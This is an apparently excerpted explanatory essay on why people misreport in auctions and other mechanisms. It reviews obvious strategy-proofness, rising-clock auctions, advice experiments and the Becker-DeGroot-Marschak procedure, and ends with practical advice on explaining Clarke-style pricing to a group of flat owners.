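Li argues that people struggle with sealed bids because, to see that an honest bid is best, they have to compare it with other bids separately for each thing their rivals might do. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the point where it first departs from any other strategy, its worst possible result is at least as good as the other's best. A bidder can then see that it is best without going case by case. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone.

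Bidder 2 values the painting at 7. In a sealed auction, an honest bid may leave her with nothing, while a bid of 9 might win the painting for free and gain her 7. Honesty isn't obviously dominant here because its worst result is below the best result of lying. In a rising auction that has reached 5, leaving gives her zero, and staying until 7 can't give her less. Once the price has passed 7, staying can't gain her anything and may lose her money.

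This remedy isn't available for most problems where VCG is useful. Li proves that under an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can make every member strictly better off by lying together. Agents 2 and 3 could do that in the yard, so no procedure that produces the Clarke outcomes and payments there can be obviously strategy-proof. Gonczarowski and colleagues cite a similar impossibility result for efficient auctions of only two items, even when each bidder's value for the pair is the sum of her values for the two items.

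It is also unclear how much of the improvement Li's theory explains. A rising auction differs from a sealed one in several ways, which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated in a 2022 experiment with students in Berlin. They measured the average distance between bids and values, with 66 to 72 subjects per format. Zhang reviews their results.

| Change to the auction | Share of the total improvement |
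|---|---|
| Bidders submit sealed bids, then watch a rising clock play them out | About 50% |
| Bidders drop out live, without seeing when rivals leave | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Bidders also see when rivals leave | Almost 40% |

Only the second change makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, and it contributed least. However, these shares exclude the first three rounds. In the first round, which is the one that matters for people who will face a mechanism only once, bids differed from bidders' values by about 12 to 15 euros in the sealed formats and 6 to 10 euros in the live ones. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suspect that familiarity contributed to this difference, because live bidding had no such advantage when they added Li's surcharge.

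Zhang explains the effect of the clock differently. Suppose a bidder values an object at $3.50, bids must be whole dollars, and a tie means no sale. Her best bid is $4. To see that $4 is better than $7, she has to consider three cases, where the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. Comparing neighbouring bids takes only one case. Bids of $4 and $5 give different results only if the highest rival bid is $4, when bidding $5 wins the object at a 50-cent loss. Bids of $3 and $4 give different results only if the highest rival bid is $3, when bidding $4 wins it at a 50-cent gain. She can find the best bid from any starting point by moving to a better neighbouring bid until there isn't one.

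A rising clock prompts a bidder to make this comparison at every price, even if she has already submitted her bid and is only watching. With the menu description, she still has to choose a single number, and Zhang thinks this is why it didn't help in the auction. Zhang admits that a null result can have other causes, and that people may have learned from watching the clock simply because it showed them the consequences of their bids. Comparing neighbouring bids also doesn't explain why people overbid rather than underbid, or why seeing rivals leave helps.

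In one of Li's experiments without money, people take turns choosing from the remaining prizes. When they choose live, 93% of games end as theory predicts, compared with 64% when they submit rankings in advance. Bó and Hakimov added an intermediate format in which people pick one prize at a time but may lose it and have to pick again. This makes neighbouring choices easy to compare without making honesty obviously dominant. According to Zhang, the intermediate format raised honesty only from 72% to 75%, while the obviously strategy-proof version reached 98%. Obvious strategy-proofness therefore seems to matter a good deal here, although it got people no better prizes than the intermediate format did.

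Zhang describes an obviously strategy-proof procedure for dividing a fixed supply among people who each have an ideal amount. It asks each person, unit by unit, whether to stop or continue. People made better individual choices than when they reported their ideal amounts directly, but the final division was right no more often, apparently because mistakes accumulated over the steps.

### Telling people that honesty pays

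A much simpler approach is to tell people what the theory recommends. Masuda and colleagues ran Vickrey auctions at Osaka University in which three bidders competed for two identical units over 25 paid rounds. Before bidding, 63 subjects received written advice that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their true values, whatever the others bid. The experimenters asked them to consider whether the advice was true and left them free to ignore it. Another 48 subjects received no advice.

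Advice raised the share of bids that exactly matched the bidder's value from 20.6% to 46.9%. *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof* (Masuda, Sakai and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that overbidding fell from 63% of bids to 45%, and underbidding from 16% to 8%. More than 60% of the subjects had a perfect score on a quiz about the rules, so people who didn't know how the auction worked can't have made most of the untruthful bids.

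Subjects might have followed the advice only to please the experimenters, so the researchers gave the same advice to bidders in a pay-your-bid auction, where it is wrong. The share of honest bids rose by only about 3 percentage points there, so most of the effect in the Vickrey auction seems to come from people recognising that the advice was right. The two auctions took place more than a year apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Even with correct advice, more than half of the bids were not honest.

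Masuda and colleagues also cite a 2018 matching experiment by Guillen and Hakimov. People reported more truthfully when they were told that the mechanism was strategy-proof, but less truthfully when it was explained to them in detail. The later results on deferred acceptance are consistent with this.

### Asking one person what she would pay

Researchers often need to know one person's willingness to pay when there are no rivals to set her price. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure draws the price at random. A buyer states the most she would pay and buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than that amount. A seller states the least she would accept and sells at the drawn price if it is at least that amount. As Zhang points out, this is a second-price auction with one bidder and a random price, so reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in that auction.

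Suppose a seller owns a card that is worth $2 to her. Asking for $2 avoids two mistakes. If she asks for $3 and the drawn price is $2.50, she keeps the card and misses a gain of 50 cents. If she asks for $1 and the drawn price is $1.50, she sells the card at a loss of 50 cents.

In 2014, Cason and Plott gave people a card like this, worth $2, and five out of six subjects named a different price on their first decision. Since they all knew the card's value, unusual tastes can't explain the answers. Many subjects must have misread the procedure, perhaps by assuming that their own number would be the price, as some of the bidders with the menu description did. This is a problem for any study that treats such answers as people's true values, including one testing whether utility is quasi-linear.

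One possible improvement is to replace the single number with a list of prices and ask at each one whether the person would trade. This makes the neighbouring choices visible, as Zhang recommends. But a list does not guarantee truthful answers. When Harstad tried such lists in second-price auctions in 2000, bidders tended to underbid, and their answers varied widely.

### Explaining prices in practice

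For selling a single item, the best-supported choice is a rising-price auction in which bidders can see their rivals leave. In experiments at several laboratories, people bid much more honestly in this format than in a sealed-bid auction. The same principle works for purchases. In the American incentive auction, each television station faced a falling price and could continue or leave and stay on the air. Li notes that a station could see that honesty was best even if it could not check the complicated algorithms that set the offers.

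The flat owners can't use a procedure with this property, so they need to explain sealed reports well. They should begin by telling each owner outright that an honest report is her best choice, whatever the others report. The Osaka experiment is good evidence for this step because it tested the same advice in a setting where it was false, but it involved students at one university and an auction rather than a public project. The advice also has to be true, and it would mislead an owner whose willingness to pay depends on what she is already paying. Li recalls that Google and the American programme that matches doctors to hospitals both wrongly told participants that their systems rewarded honesty, so people have some reason to be sceptical.

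Each owner should then hear that the others' reports set the prices that owner faces, and that the owner's own report only selects from the list. The formula probably belongs in an appendix. There is fairly strong evidence that explaining the rule this way improves understanding, but it comes from studies of matching. The evidence that it improves behaviour is weak, with one clear success in voting and none in an auction.

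A worked example may explain the rule better than a definition. The organiser could hold agent 1's other reports at 4 and 0 and raise her report for the shed step by step from zero. Until it reaches 9, the group builds the garden and she pays 2. Above 9, the group builds the shed and she pays 7. Her report never changes either price. It only determines whether she pays 5 more for something worth 6 more to her. The Berlin experiment supports this kind of demonstration for a single item. Applying it to a group's choice among projects is a guess, but it would be easy to try.

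Before the real decision, the organiser could run practice rounds and ask each owner whether a different report could have lowered her price. The threshold in the matching experiment suggests that partial understanding isn't enough for truthful reporting. Nobody has shown that coaching people past the threshold makes them report truthfully, but the organiser could at least use the answers to judge which reports to distrust.
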